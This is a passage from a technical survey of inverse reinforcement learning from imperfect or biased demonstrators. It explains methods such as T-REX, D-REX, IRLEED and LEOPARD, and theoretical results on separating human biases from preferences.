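Suppose the demonstrator totals 9.0 for uprightness and 6.0 for clearance. One available policy totals 9.5 and 6.2, and another totals 9.1 and 7.4. A learner that uses the first on 81% of runs and the second on the rest beats her by about 0.43 on each feature on average, so it outperforms her by that much however she weighs the two.

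The best guaranteed gain is never negative. For any fixed weights, some policy does at least as well as the demonstrator, and von Neumann's minimax theorem extends this to a learner that has to choose its mixture before it knows the weights. Syed and Schapire's algorithm finds the mixture as follows:

1. Give every feature the same weight.
2. Find the best policy for the current weights.
3. Shift weight away from features on which this policy beats the demonstrator and towards those on which it does not.
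4. Repeat, then return a mixture that uses each policy found equally often.

The number of rounds it needs grows with the logarithm of the number of features, so it is much faster than Abbeel and Ng's method when there are many features.

In a driving simulator, the first demonstration came from a fast driver who didn't care about collisions and had 1.1 per second. Feature matching reproduced that rate, while Syed and Schapire's learner drove just as fast with 0.5 collisions per second. Their theorem guaranteed no improvement over this driver, because no learner could exceed the top speed, so the drop in collisions went beyond the guarantee. The second driver went slowly, had 2.23 collisions per second and kept leaving the road. Feature matching reproduced all of this, but Syed and Schapire's learner drove at medium speed and had no collisions.

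The learner drove the same way when it had no driver to watch, so its improvement on the second driver came from the signs, and his demonstrations seem to have contributed nothing. This is fine if he was incompetent, but Syed and Schapire describe him as trying to hit cars. If that was really his goal, the learner acted against it.

An engineer who is unsure whether a feature is good or bad can include both the feature and its negative. But any gain on one is then an equal loss on the other, so the guaranteed gain falls to zero and the learner goes back to mimicking the demonstrator. The method also assumes that more of a good feature is always better, so someone who wants a moderate distance from the laptop would need a different feature.

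### Learning from failed attempts

Labelling an attempt as a failure is often easier than saying which features are good. Shiarlis, Messias and Whiteson (2016), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Failure*, extended maximum causal entropy to learn from successes and failures together. Their learner looks for a policy π that solves

maximise H(π) + Σₖ θₖzₖ − (λ/2)‖θ‖²

subject to μ(π) = μ_S and μ(π) − μ_F = z.

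H is the causal entropy, and μ_S and μ_F are the average feature totals of the successes and failures. The first constraint makes the learner match the successes when it starts where they did. The second defines z as the difference between the learner's feature totals and those of the failures when it starts where the failures did. The learner also chooses θ, which rewards it for making these differences large, and λ limits how much the differences count.

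In the solution, the reward weights are the sum of two sets. The learner adjusts the first set until it matches the successes, as in ordinary maximum entropy. The second set has a simple formula:

w_F = (μ(π) − μ_F)/λ.

If the learner averages 0.5 for clearance, the failures average 0.2 and λ = 1, clearance gets an extra weight of 0.3. If the failed trips kept the cup just as upright as the learner does, uprightness gets no extra weight. So a trip that went wrong on only one feature does little to discourage the behavior that was fine. To keep the weights from swinging back and forth, the algorithm starts with a large λ, so that the failures have almost no effect, and gradually lowers it.

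Because the learner must still match the successes, failures help mainly in situations that the successes didn't cover. Shiarlis and colleagues tested this with a simulated robot that had to reach a target and avoid a moving obstacle. From new starting positions, their method scored higher on the true reward than learning from successes alone, including when the failed runs also headed for the target. The advantage remained when the successes were expanded to 2,000 starting positions and the failures still had only five.

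Another test used 47 recorded trips of a real robot approaching people politely, plus 59 simulated trips in which a driver deliberately ran into people or followed them. The method again did better, but there was no true reward to score it against. Its scores were based instead on two rewards inferred by inverse reinforcement learning, one from the polite trips and one from the rude ones. The result shows that the method can recover those two rewards, but not that people would find the robot more polite.

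In all of these tests, the failures came from a person pursuing the wrong goal or a reward function that specified the wrong goal. A person who tries to do the right thing and fails produces a different pattern. If half her failures put the cup down too far left and half too far right, their average position is correct, so pushing the learner away from it would do harm. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) describes an earlier method, by Grollman and Billard (2011), that avoided this problem by having people sort failures into overshoots and undershoots by hand.

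### Ranking the demonstrations

Brown, Goo and colleagues' method, Trajectory-ranked Reward Extrapolation (T-REX), needs only demonstrations ranked by quality. Suppose a demonstrator makes three trips with clearances of 1, 2 and 3, and ranks them in that order from worst to best. A feature-matching learner would aim for the average clearance of 2. A learner that uses the ranking can infer that more clearance is better, and aim for 5 if the table has room.

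T-REX trains a neural network r that scores each state. Write R(τ) for the sum of these scores along trajectory τ. The probability that trajectory j beats trajectory i is

P(τⱼ beats τᵢ) = exp(R(τⱼ)) / (exp(R(τᵢ)) + exp(R(τⱼ))),

which is the Boltzmann model with two options. The loss is the sum of −log P over all pairs in which j ranks above i. For the trips with clearances of 1 and 3, a reward equal to clearance gives the correct order a probability of 88% and a loss of 0.13. A reward of zero everywhere gives 50% and a loss of 0.69, so even one ranked pair counts against the zero reward, which fits any set of unranked demonstrations.

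A handful of ranked demonstrations provides few pairs to compare, so T-REX cuts them into random snippets and labels a snippet from a higher-ranked demonstration as better than one from a lower-ranked demonstration. Some labels will be wrong, since a poor demonstration may contain a good stretch, but this gives the network far more pairs to train on. Once the network is trained, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm searches for behaviour that the network scores highly.

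Brown and colleagues tested T-REX in 2019 on Atari video games and simulated walking robots. They report that it often scored more than twice as high as the best demonstration and tolerated considerable errors in the ranking. It also worked when the only ranking was the order of a novice's attempts, assuming the novice was improving. For the walking robots, the demonstrators were programs partway through training, and the researchers ranked their demonstrations by true reward. People's rankings may contain errors that are less random than those tested.

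### Making a ranking out of noise

Ranking is tedious for people, and it is impossible for old recordings if nobody remembers which attempts were better. Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, proposed a way to generate rankings automatically. Their method, Disturbance-based Reward Extrapolation (D-REX), has four steps:

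1. Train a policy to predict the demonstrator's action in each state. This is called behavioural cloning.
2. Run the cloned policy with several levels of added noise.
3. Label every trajectory as better than those produced with more noise.
4. Learn a reward from these labels with T-REX, and optimise it.

The idea is that noise disrupts whatever the demonstrator was doing right. If spills become more common as the noise increases, spilling is probably bad. If the robot hums equally loudly at every noise level, the humming probably doesn't matter.

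They also worked out when a learner is guaranteed to outperform its demonstrator. Suppose the learned reward is w·φ(s), where the absolute values of the weights sum to at most 1, and it differs from the true reward by at most e in any state. Let J* be the highest possible total under the true reward and J_D the demonstrators' average total. Let d be the largest difference in any feature's expected total between the learner and a truly optimal policy. The learner beats the demonstrators if

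J* − J_D > d + 2e/(1 − γ).

Under the learned reward, the learner earns at most d less than the optimal policy. Switching from the learned reward to the true one changes each policy's total by at most e/(1 − γ), so under the true reward the learner earns at most d + 2e/(1 − γ) less than the optimal policy. The right side is this bound, and the left side is how much less the demonstrators earn than the optimal policy.

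With γ = 0.9, e = 0.05 and d = 0.5, the right side is 1.5. If the best possible total is 8, the learner is certain to beat demonstrators who average 6 but might not beat those who average 7. With γ = 0.99, the same reward error would add 10 to the right side instead of 1.

The guarantee does not hold when the demonstrators are nearly perfect, when the search for a good policy produces one very different from the best, or when the learned reward is badly wrong in even a single state, including one that no demonstration visited. A learner can still outperform its teachers without meeting the guarantee's condition, which nobody can check in practice because it depends on the true reward.

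Rankings help by reducing the reward error. Brown and colleagues prove that a complete ranking of policies narrows the possible rewards at least as much as knowing the best policy does. They also show that if each comparison rules out a random half of the remaining rewards, about seven comparisons rule out 99% of them. Comparisons between noise levels probably rule out far fewer, because they are far from random: each one contrasts steadier with less steady behaviour.

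Brown and colleagues report that, in simulated robot tasks and Atari games, D-REX could significantly surpass the demonstrator and outperformed standard imitation methods. They describe it as the first method to surpass its demonstrator this way without rewards, rankings or other help from people.

D-REX assumes that the demonstrations are better than random behaviour and that more noise always makes behaviour worse. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) argues that the second assumption may fail in more complex tasks. The first can hold overall but fail for one feature. Suppose a demonstrator carries the cup well but always passes too close to the laptop. Adding noise makes the arm wander, on average further from the laptop. The noisier trips have more clearance and the learner assumes they are worse, so it will infer that clearance is bad.

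Performance rarely falls at a steady rate as noise increases, even when noise always does harm. A little noise may have almost no effect, and beyond some level the arm may drop the cup every time. D-REX still treats 5% noise as worse than none, and 95% as worse than 90%, although those comparisons provide little information about the reward. Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2021) addressed this with Self-Supervised Reward Regression (SSRR), which fits an S-shaped curve to estimate how performance falls with noise, then trains the reward to match the curve. The reward should then change sharply with noise only where the curve is steep. However, the curve depends on an initial reward estimate from the same demonstrations, so it can carry over a bias in them.

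D-REX and SSRR also have to run deliberately bad policies, which does little harm in a video game but is less attractive with a real robot arm that could spill hot coffee.

### Estimating each person's skill

Beliaev and Pedarsani use a different kind of information, namely who gave each demonstration. They assume that everyone shares one true reward but may misjudge it and may also act unreliably. Demonstrator i acts as if the reward were

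rᵢ(s, a) = (w + εᵢ)·φ(s, a),

and chooses actions with her own rationality coefficient βᵢ. The vector εᵢ is her bias. Their method, IRLEED, starts with guesses for all of these and alternates between two steps:

1. For each person, compute the policy that the current w, εᵢ and βᵢ predict.
2. Let gᵢ be her demonstrated feature totals minus the predicted ones. Move w in the direction Σ βᵢgᵢ, move each εᵢ in the direction βᵢgᵢ, and raise βᵢ if (w + εᵢ)·gᵢ is positive or lower it if it is negative.

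Reliable people have more influence on the shared weights. The learner raises its estimate of someone's reliability when she does better by her own apparent standards than the model predicts.

The shared reward is hard to recover because each person's bias is added to it. With every β equal to 1, the people who go wide on 90%, 80% and 40% of trips have apparent clearance weights of 2.20, 1.39 and −0.41. A shared weight of zero fits these perfectly if each person's whole preference is a bias, but so does a shared weight of 10 with different biases. Beliaev and Pedarsani acknowledge that the true weights are only one of many best fits and that they can't guarantee finding them. Their neural-network version penalises large biases. In this example, penalising the squared biases gives a shared weight of 1.06, the average of the three apparent weights. That is a sensible estimate if people's biases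 cancel out, but if most of them share a habit, the learner will treat it as part of the goal.

On small simulated grids with five demonstrators, IRLEED scored 30.3% higher on average than maximum entropy. Its advantage was largest when demonstrators reliably pursued slightly wrong goals. The next test was Lunar Lander, a simulated moon landing, with three artificial demonstrators. The scores below are multiples of the best demonstrator's score, for learners that could practise in the simulator.

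| Demonstrators | Average demonstrator | Standard method | IRLEED |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased and erratic | 0.46 | 0.68 | 1.28 |
| Biased but consistent | 0.57 | 0.94 | 1.30 |

IRLEED beat the best demonstrator in both cases, although it fell short of expert play. Its scores come to roughly 220 points, while the best demonstrator in the test with clean data scored 277. The artificial demonstrators also had random biases, the case that suits the method best.

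Two other tests were less favourable or harder to interpret:

- In two Atari games, IRLEED learned from a trained program and recordings of skilled human players. On the combined data it scored 910 in Space Invaders and 9,336 in Qbert, compared with 755 and 8,182 for the standard method. But the human recordings were screenshots from web browsers, with different colours and timing, so the test was mostly about mismatched recordings rather than poor play.
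- On a simulated hopping robot, the researchers mixed one expert trajectory with a mediocre one and a very poor one. IRLEED outperformed the standard method on the mixture, but both did worse than when they learned from the expert alone.

Beliaev and Pedarsani's method needs a record of who gave each demonstration. *Imitating the Imperfect* describes a method that infers different levels of expertise within a mixed dataset, again without many rankings. Kim and colleagues use declared bounds instead of guessing skill from behaviour, but somebody has to set the bounds.

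### Combining several kinds of feedback

In practice a person may be able to give some demonstrations, label a few failures and answer some comparisons. Brown, Ek and Mullins (2025), in *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings*, turn all of these into rankings. Their method, LEOPARD, places good demonstrations above everything the learner has done so far and bad demonstrations below it. It adds any rankings within each group, and treats each answer to a comparison as a separate ranking of two. For each trajectory τ that has others below it, the model gives the probability

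exp(βR(τ)) / (exp(βR(τ)) + Σ exp(βR(τ′))),

where the sum covers every trajectory τ′ ranked below τ. With only two trajectories, this is the T-REX formula. The learner fits the reward, trains a policy on it, adds the policy's new behaviour to the ranking and repeats.

LEOPARD clearly outperformed two existing methods on all four simulated tasks when it had both comparisons and good demonstrations. On Half Cheetah, a running robot, it scored 5,650, compared with 1,540 for the best alternative. The table shows LEOPARD's average final scores with different kinds of feedback. Ant is a four-legged robot, and Cliff Walking is a grid with a cliff edge to avoid.

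| Feedback | Half Cheetah | Cliff Walking | Lunar Lander | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 4,960 | −252 | −163 | 1,510 |
| Good demonstrations | 5,020 | 580 | −34 | 3,000 |
| Comparisons and good demonstrations | 5,650 | 670 | −140 | 2,630 |
| Good and bad demonstrations | 2,870 | 883 | −169 | 754 |
| All three | 3,640 | 514 | −120 | 1,580 |

Replacing some of the good demonstrations with bad ones lowered the scores of both robots by more than chance would easily explain. In the other two tasks, the differences were small relative to the variation between runs. Since the researchers kept the total amount of feedback roughly constant, the lower scores show only that the bad demonstrations were less useful than the good ones they replaced, not that they did harm. The bad demonstrations came from programs trained to earn as little reward as possible. A demonstration of extremely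 bad running probably gives a learner little information about how to run well, whereas a fall from a cliff shows exactly what to avoid.

These tests provide little evidence about learning from mediocre people. All the feedback was artificial, the good demonstrations came from the best trained programs, and the comparisons followed the same formula that the learner assumed. The method could also hold back a learner with mediocre teachers, because it always ranks good demonstrations above the learner's own behaviour. If the learner starts to do better than its teacher, the next round of training will count the improvement as a mistake. Comparisons between the learner's own attempts can counteract this, but somebody has to provide them.

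### When the learner rewards the wrong thing

A ranking shows which trips were better but not why. Suppose a careful demonstrator moves slowly. Her three trips have clearances of 1, 2 and 3 and take 20, 30 and 40 steps, and she ranks the last one highest. A reward equal to clearance explains the ranking, and so does a reward of 0.1 for every step, which gives totals of 2, 3 and 4. The two rewards have the same loss because the differences in total reward between trips are identical. If the learner optimises the first, the arm keeps the coffee away from the laptop, but if it optimises the second, the arm holds the cup in the air until time runs out.

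T-REX removes this shortcut by comparing snippets of equal length, so a constant reward per step cancels out and can't affect which one scores higher. But a network can still learn to reward slow movement, since the better trips were also slower. D-REX has a similar problem. Noise makes the arm shake, so smoother movement accompanies better performance at every noise level, and a network that learns to reward smoothness could score a motionless arm highest.

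More rankings of the same kind won't help, because both explanations will still fit them. The learner needs trips that would be ranked differently under each explanation, such as a quick one with plenty of clearance and a slow one that nearly touches the laptop. A person could compare these two trips in a few seconds.

Optimisation makes such errors worse because it searches for whatever the learned reward scores highest, which may be far from anything in the demonstrations. *Imitating the Imperfect* raises this as a weakness of both T-REX and D-REX, which fix the reward before they train the policy. LEOPARD partly remedies this by repeatedly retraining the reward. Once the arm starts to hover with the cup, LEOPARD ranks those trajectories below the good demonstrations, which makes the reward for waiting harder to sustain. The same rule also penalises a learner for overtaking its teacher,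 so LEOPARD gives up some of the improvement that rankings were meant to allow.

Some evidence suggests that the problem is manageable. Brown and colleagues found that T-REX's learned rewards accurately predicted the true scores of trajectories that were far better than any in the demonstrations. However, they tested it on games and on robots whose task was to run forward as fast as possible, where doing more of what the better demonstrators did is usually right. By contrast, when a person is carrying coffee, more clearance is better only up to a point.

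### Text as a demonstration

Language models that learn from text people wrote fit the same framework. The state is the text so far, the action is the next word or piece of a word, and a whole document is a trajectory. Training a model to predict the next word is behavioural cloning, so a model trained only this way tends to reproduce the writers' errors as well as their knowledge. Many developers then use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of answers and a reward model learns to predict their choices. This method uses the same formula for comparisons as T-REX and gives the language model a chance to write better than its average source.

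*Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models* (Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) cites Wulfmeier and colleagues (2024) and Joselowitz and colleagues (2025) for the view that such training is a form of inverse reinforcement learning, because it is meant to recover the objectives behind what people write and choose.

Murthy and colleagues apply this view to politeness. Suppose someone bakes a cake that deserves one star out of five, and a friend calls it "not amazing". The comment is a poor demonstration of accuracy, but it may be a good demonstration of trying to be both honest and kind. A learner that assumed accuracy was the only goal would treat the kindness as an error to correct.

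Their model gives each remark a total utility

U = ω₁U_informative + ω₂U_social + ω₃U_presentational,

where the last term measures how well the remark conveys the balance of honesty and kindness that the speaker wants to project. The probability of a remark is proportional to exp(αU), so α plays the role of the rationality coefficient. The researchers asked language models to choose among eight remarks in situations like this one, and inferred the weights from how often they chose each.

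When models were instructed to be informative, kind or both, their weights shifted in predictable directions, but further than people's did under the same instructions. The researchers also followed eight training runs, which combined two base models, two sets of feedback and two training algorithms. The largest shifts came in the first quarter of preference training. The choice of base model, and so of the text it had learned from, appeared to matter more than the feedback or algorithm. If that holds more widely, preference training may do less to correct habits learned from the original text than developers hope.

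But the evidence is limited. On new data, the inferred weights had an average squared error of 0.03, compared with 0.06 for weights picked at random. They therefore predict the models' choices better than chance, but this doesn't prove that the three goals are the right ones. The training runs used fairly small models, and the task was a multiple-choice question about remarks such as "not amazing". Kim and colleagues' arithmetic experiment is a more direct test of learning from imperfect text, but its demonstrators were simulated.

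## Can a systematic bias be told apart from an unusual goal?

Unlike random mistakes, a systematic bias pushes a person's choices the same way each time in the same circumstances, as a goal does. If someone sets out for a vegetarian café every week but ends up in a doughnut shop, she may like doughnuts best, or she may keep giving in to a temptation she means to resist.

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, built a model that allows for both explanations. In their example, Alice takes the shortest path to the café but stops at a doughnut shop on the way. Another branch of the shop was closer to where she started, so her route makes little sense if she wanted a doughnut all along. If she wanted to eat at the café, she failed to do so.

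### Giving in on the way to lunch

Hyperbolic discounting can explain this. A reward that is d steps away counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its full value, where k measures how strongly the person favours the present. Suppose k = 1, a doughnut is worth 10 and a meal at the café is worth 18. At the start, the shop on her route is six steps away and the café is eight. The doughnut counts for 10/7 ≈ 1.4 and the meal for 18/9 = 2, so she heads for the café. Once the shop is one step away and the café three, the doughnut counts for 5 and the meal for 4.5, so she goes into the shop instead.

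An ordinary discount factor can't produce this reversal. The café is always two steps further away than the shop, so discounting multiplies its value relative to the shop's by γ² wherever she is standing, and her preference never changes.

Alice didn't foresee the temptation, so she is what Evans and colleagues call a Naive planner. Beth has the same values but is Sophisticated, meaning she correctly predicts her own future choices. She knows that on the short route she would end up with a doughnut, worth 1.4 to her now. A ten-step route that avoids the shop gets her the meal, worth 18/11 ≈ 1.6, so she takes the longer route.

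We can also work backwards from Alice's choices to the value of the meal. If the doughnut is worth 10, k = 1 and Alice makes no random errors, the meal must be worth between 12.9 and 20. She would not have set out for the café if it were worth less, and she would not have given in to the doughnut if it were worth more. With k = 0.1, the range is 11.3 to 11.8. The inferred size of her preference depends on k, but for any positive k the learner concludes that she prefers the meal, even though she ate the doughnut.

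The full model uses Bayes' theorem to estimate the person's values, k, noise level, beliefs and type (Naive, Sophisticated or not hyperbolic) together. Beliefs matter because Beth's long route also passes a noodle shop. If the shop was closed and she may not have known, she may have wanted noodles and settled for the café. Her route is then evidence that she likes noodles, but only to the extent that she believed the shop was open.

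Evans and colleagues compared the model's conclusions with people's:

- They showed 120 people Alice's or Beth's trip, along with two earlier trips that suggested a preference for the café. People rated giving in to temptation, or avoiding it, as the best explanation.
- Another 71 people had no information about the person's preferences or knowledge, and wrote their own explanations. They mentioned false beliefs and ordinary preferences more often than temptation, and the model also ranked temptation lower.
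- A further 50 people saw someone go to the doughnut shop twice and take the long way to the café once. The model gave a 59% probability that this person preferred the café, and 54% of the people agreed. A model without hyperbolic discounting concluded that the person preferred doughnuts.

The last comparison is weak, since 27 of 50 people is about what guessing would produce. Overall, the experiments suggest that the model explains behaviour much as people do, though people's explanations could be wrong too.

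### Every reward fits some planner

Evans and colleagues' model reaches sensible conclusions partly because it allows only a few kinds of bias. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what a learner can infer if it allows any kind of bias. They describe a person by a reward R and a planner p, a rule that turns any reward into a policy. The planner contains all her rationality and biases. A pair (p, R) explains her policy π if p(R) = π.

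Suppose a demonstrator always carries the coffee along the wide route. All of these pairs explain it:

- She is fully rational. The wide route is worth 1 to her and the close route 0.
- She is fully anti-rational and always picks the worst option. The wide route is worth −1 and the close route 0.
- She has no preferences. Both routes are worth 0, and her planner picks the wide one whatever the reward.

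A robot should go wide to help the rational demonstrator and close to help the anti-rational one. If the demonstrator has no preferences, the choice doesn't matter.

The same construction works for any policy. We can make Alice fully rational by giving every action she takes a reward of 1 and every other action 0. Under this reward, she wanted to walk towards the café and turn off at the last moment, and she made no mistake. Any reward can explain any policy, because a planner can output the policy whatever the reward is. Observing her in more environments doesn't help, since the planner can output her policy in those too.

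These explanations look contrived, so a natural response is to prefer simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, known as its Kolmogorov complexity. Their argument then goes as follows:

1. Take the simplest pair that explains the policy. One more instruction, which applies the planner to the reward, turns its program into a program for the policy. The policy is therefore hardly more complex than the simplest pair.
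2. A few more instructions turn the policy into any of the three pairs above. For example, "reward 1 for what the policy does and 0 for anything else" takes about a line, and so does "pick the action with the highest reward".
3. All three pairs are therefore almost as simple as the simplest possible explanation.
4. Reversing the sign of the true reward, and making the planner reverse it back, gives another pair that explains the policy. This takes very little extra code, so simplicity can't distinguish what a person wants from its exact opposite.
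5. The true pair is probably much more complex than the three contrived ones, because it has to specify the size of every bias. For instance, an irrelevant number can change how much people will pay for something, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

A standard simplicity prior halves the probability of an explanation for every extra bit in its program. If the true pair is 100 bits longer than a contrived one, the odds against it are about 10³⁰ to 1. If the true reward and its opposite are equally probable, their average is zero, so a learner that plans for the average reward has no basis for preferring one action to another.

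### What the theorem assumes

The proof assumes that the learner knows what the person would do in every state and exactly how the environment works. This makes the result stronger, since a real learner knows less. The proof also assumes a deterministic policy and finitely many actions, although Armstrong and Mindermann say the setting can also represent choices that look random.

The proof also requires a programming language in which operations such as "pick the largest" and "reverse the sign" are short. They are short in ordinary languages, but there is no agreed definition of a reasonable language, and somebody could design one in which the true pair has the shortest program. Penalising slow programs as well as long ones doesn't avoid the problem, though for two of the three contrived pairs the proof then requires a planner that can read the reward's code.

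Armstrong and Mindermann argue for step 5 but do not prove it. They point out that people disagree with each other, and with their own earlier judgements, about what is rational, and that nobody has found a simple rule for separating biases from preferences. If step 5 is false, the true pair may be among the simplest, but the contrived pairs and the pair with the opposite reward are still among them too.

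The result applies to a learner that relies only on observed behaviour and a preference for simplicity. It leaves open what the learner could infer with additional assumptions about what people want or how well they plan. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and argue that people must share some of them because people often agree about each other's motives.

Evidence other than behaviour might also help. In one of their examples, a poker player called Alice calls with a very strong hand. She may want Bob's money and have worked out from her cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing, and have guessed from his confidence that he has the better hand. If Alice were a computer program, reading her code could show which calculation she had made, but we would still have to be sure that a variable labelled "probability of winning" actually represented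 that probability.

### Learning the bias from other tasks

One option is to assume a particular bias, but assuming the wrong one can lead to strange conclusions. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) gives the example of a student who underestimates how long a paper will take. She expects it to take two weeks, starts a month before the deadline, and still misses it. A learner that assumes hyperbolic discounting might infer that she enjoys writing late at night, and delete her draft so that she can enjoy writing it again.

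Shah and colleagues instead trained a neural network to act as the planner. It takes a map and a reward and produces a policy. They assumed that a person plans in the same way in similar tasks, and tried two further assumptions:

- **Known rewards.** We know what the person wanted in some tasks. The learner trains the network on those, keeps it fixed, and searches for the rewards that make it reproduce her behaviour in the other tasks.
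- **Near-optimality.** We know none of her rewards but assume that she plans fairly well. The learner trains the network to imitate a simulated optimal planner and uses it to infer a first set of rewards. It then adjusts the network and the rewards together to fit her behaviour.

Both assumptions make the anti-rational explanation unlikely. When the researchers removed the optimal starting point from the second method, its average score fell from 86.4% to 2.6% of the maximum possible reward, about what the impossibility result would lead us to expect.

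They tested the methods on small grids with simulated demonstrators, using 8,000 demonstrations each time. The table shows how much of the maximum reward a robot earned by planning with the inferred rewards. An overconfident demonstrator expects the most likely outcome of an action to be even more likely than it is. For the last column, they replaced the network with an exact calculation that assumes a near-optimal demonstrator.

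| Demonstrator | Network, assumes optimal | Network, assumes Boltzmann | Network, known rewards | Network, near-optimality | Exact calculation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 87.3% | 73.9% | 86.9% | 88.5% | 98.1% |
| Naive | 86.4% | 74.4% | 91.1% | 87.5% | 96.1% |
| Overconfident | 87.5% | 70.7% | 82.1% | 86.7% | 97.5% |
| Naive, with noise | 52.8% | 77.3% | 98.5% | 75.8% | 47.7% |
| Overconfident, with noise | 7.0% | 84.1% | 79.2% | 86.3% | 8.7% |
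| Average of all 12 types | 67.0% | 79.7% | 89.5% | 86.4% | 71.9% |

On average, both ways of learning the planner beat both standard assumptions. For the six demonstrator types without noise, however, both methods averaged about 87%, the same as the network that assumed optimality. For the six noisy types, the near-optimality method averaged 86%, compared with 85% for the network that assumed a Boltzmann demonstrator. The near-optimality method therefore seems to have learned mainly whether the demonstrator was noisy, and little about her particular bias. Known rewards helped more, especially with noisy hyperbolic discounters.

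Without noise, the exact calculation scored higher than either learned planner for every type of demonstrator, even though its assumption was slightly wrong for the biased ones. Shah and colleagues concluded that the loss from approximating planning with a network was far larger than the benefit of learning the bias, though better networks would reduce that loss.

It is also hard to know a real person's rewards. If we give someone a game with points, she may also care about finishing early or looking competent. Her biases in the game may differ from her biases at work, and Shah and colleagues acknowledge that treating them as the same is a strong assumption.

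### When she misunderstands the controls

Some apparent biases are false beliefs about how the world works. Suppose the joystick works backwards and the demonstrator hasn't noticed. On 80% of trips she pushes it towards the wide side, so the arm goes to the close side. A learner that assumes she understands the controls infers a clearance weight of −1.39, while one that knows about her mistake infers +1.39. From these trips alone, a learner can't tell whether she misunderstands the controls or understands them and likes to pass close to the laptop.

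Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, also solve this with tasks where the reward is known, such as steering to a marked target. They use the maximum causal entropy model from earlier, but replace the true transition probabilities with the person's own beliefs T:

Q(s, a) = Σ T(s′ | s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)].

The learner looks for the T that makes her actions in the known tasks most probable. It then keeps T fixed while it infers the reward in a new task.

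One known task is not enough, because if the target is always in the same place, the learner can explain anything the demonstrator does by supposing that she expects every action to lead there. Placing targets on both sides of the table rules this out. Reddy and colleagues also tried limiting the possible beliefs by assuming that she expects only movements the real arm could make. The learner then has to work out only which command she thinks she is giving.

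In a simulated grid, standard inverse reinforcement learning could not recover the rewards of demonstrators with false beliefs until it used the beliefs inferred by this method. The researchers also had 12 people play Lunar Lander, and found beliefs that explained the players' actions better than the game's true physics did. The system used these beliefs to replace each command with one that had the effect the player expected, which helped people land. This suggests that the inferred beliefs were useful, but they may not exactly match what the players believed, because a flexible model of beliefs can also fit slow reactions and other errors.

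### Demonstrators who are still learning

Reddy and colleagues assume that the person's beliefs stay the same, but someone who keeps using a reversed joystick will probably notice. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies an observer who watches a person improve and can see what she does but not how much reward she gets.

They measure her progress by her regret, which is the total reward she has lost so far compared with taking the best option every time. In their first model, her average regret per trip falls towards zero. The observer can guess that her best option is the one she took last. If she can lose at most 1 per trip, the observer's first guess loses at most 1, and each later guess loses what she lost on the previous trip. The observer's total loss is therefore at most 1 plus her regret. If she has lost 100 over 10,000 trips,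 the observer has lost at most 101, or about 0.01 per trip.

However, Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that no method is guaranteed to learn how much such a person values her other options. She may settle on her favourite and rarely try anything else, and then an observer can learn almost nothing from her behaviour about whether her second choice is terrible or nearly as good as her favourite.

In their second model, a person always chooses noisily, with a known β, and her own estimates of the rewards approach the truth at a limited rate. She occasionally takes worse options, so the observer can eventually infer what they are worth from how often she takes them. For a single repeated choice, the observer compares how often she has taken each option, as in the two-route example. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the observer's average error then shrinks over time, provided the rewards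 add up to a known total. They conjecture, but do not prove, that the observer can also come to match her choice probabilities at a similar rate.

Both models assume that the person's mistakes fade. But Alice may give in at the doughnut shop every week for years, and an observer who assumed she was improving would eventually conclude that she wanted doughnuts.

### Looking only a few steps ahead

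People may also plan further ahead in some situations than in others, for example because they are short of time. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) models this with a method called SC-AIRL, which learns one reward and several policies. Each policy adds up that reward over a different number of steps and uses a learned estimate for later rewards. Another network sets the weight of each policy based on the current state.

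They tested it on two real-time simulations, using episodes the learner hadn't seen. In a pedestrian-crossing task with 52 people, it predicted 64.7% of actions correctly, compared with 54.9% for a standard method that assumes unlimited foresight. In a highway-overtaking task with 47 people, the figures were 71.8% and 62.9%. Measures of inferred planning depth also correlated with self-reported anxiety and impulsive movement, which is some evidence that the depths describe something real.

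The researchers found that the inferred reward was consistent with the one the standard method learned, so these results don't show that it is more accurate. Most of the improvement probably came from a better description of how people plan. A mixture of several policies can also fit more patterns of behaviour than a single policy, whether or not the patterns come from limited foresight.

Limited foresight changes which rewards are equivalent, though. In the earlier example, the reward had a bonus of 4.5 for approaching the laptop and a penalty of 5 for leaving it. These cancel out after discounting, so they don't affect someone who plans the whole trip, but someone who looks one step ahead sees only the bonus and takes the close route. SC-AIRL leaves out the standard method's shaping term because any such bonus in the shared reward would affect each policy differently. This is another assumption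 about the reward that doesn't come from the demonstrations.

### The same problem in economics

Economists use dynamic discrete choice models to infer preferences from sequences of choices. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) survey both fields and show that they developed closely related mathematics despite their separate origins. Both arrive at the Boltzmann model's choice probabilities.

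Economists usually attribute the randomness to things the analyst can't see, and assume that the person chooses optimally. On the 20 trips when the demonstrator took the close route, someone may have been standing on the wide side. The formula and the fitted weight can be the same whether she took the close route by mistake or for a good reason, but a robot that always goes wide corrects her mistakes in the first case and ignores her good reasons in the second.

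Rawat and Rust describe both fields as assuming that people maximise expected reward, given their beliefs about what will happen. In both fields, many rewards explain the same behaviour, and the problem is worse when beliefs and patience are also unknown. For any discount factor below 1 and any transition probabilities, Cao and colleagues' formula from earlier gives a reward that explains the policy perfectly. The learner therefore can't tell from a person's behaviour in a single environment whether she is patient or impatient, or whether she is well informed or badly mistaken.

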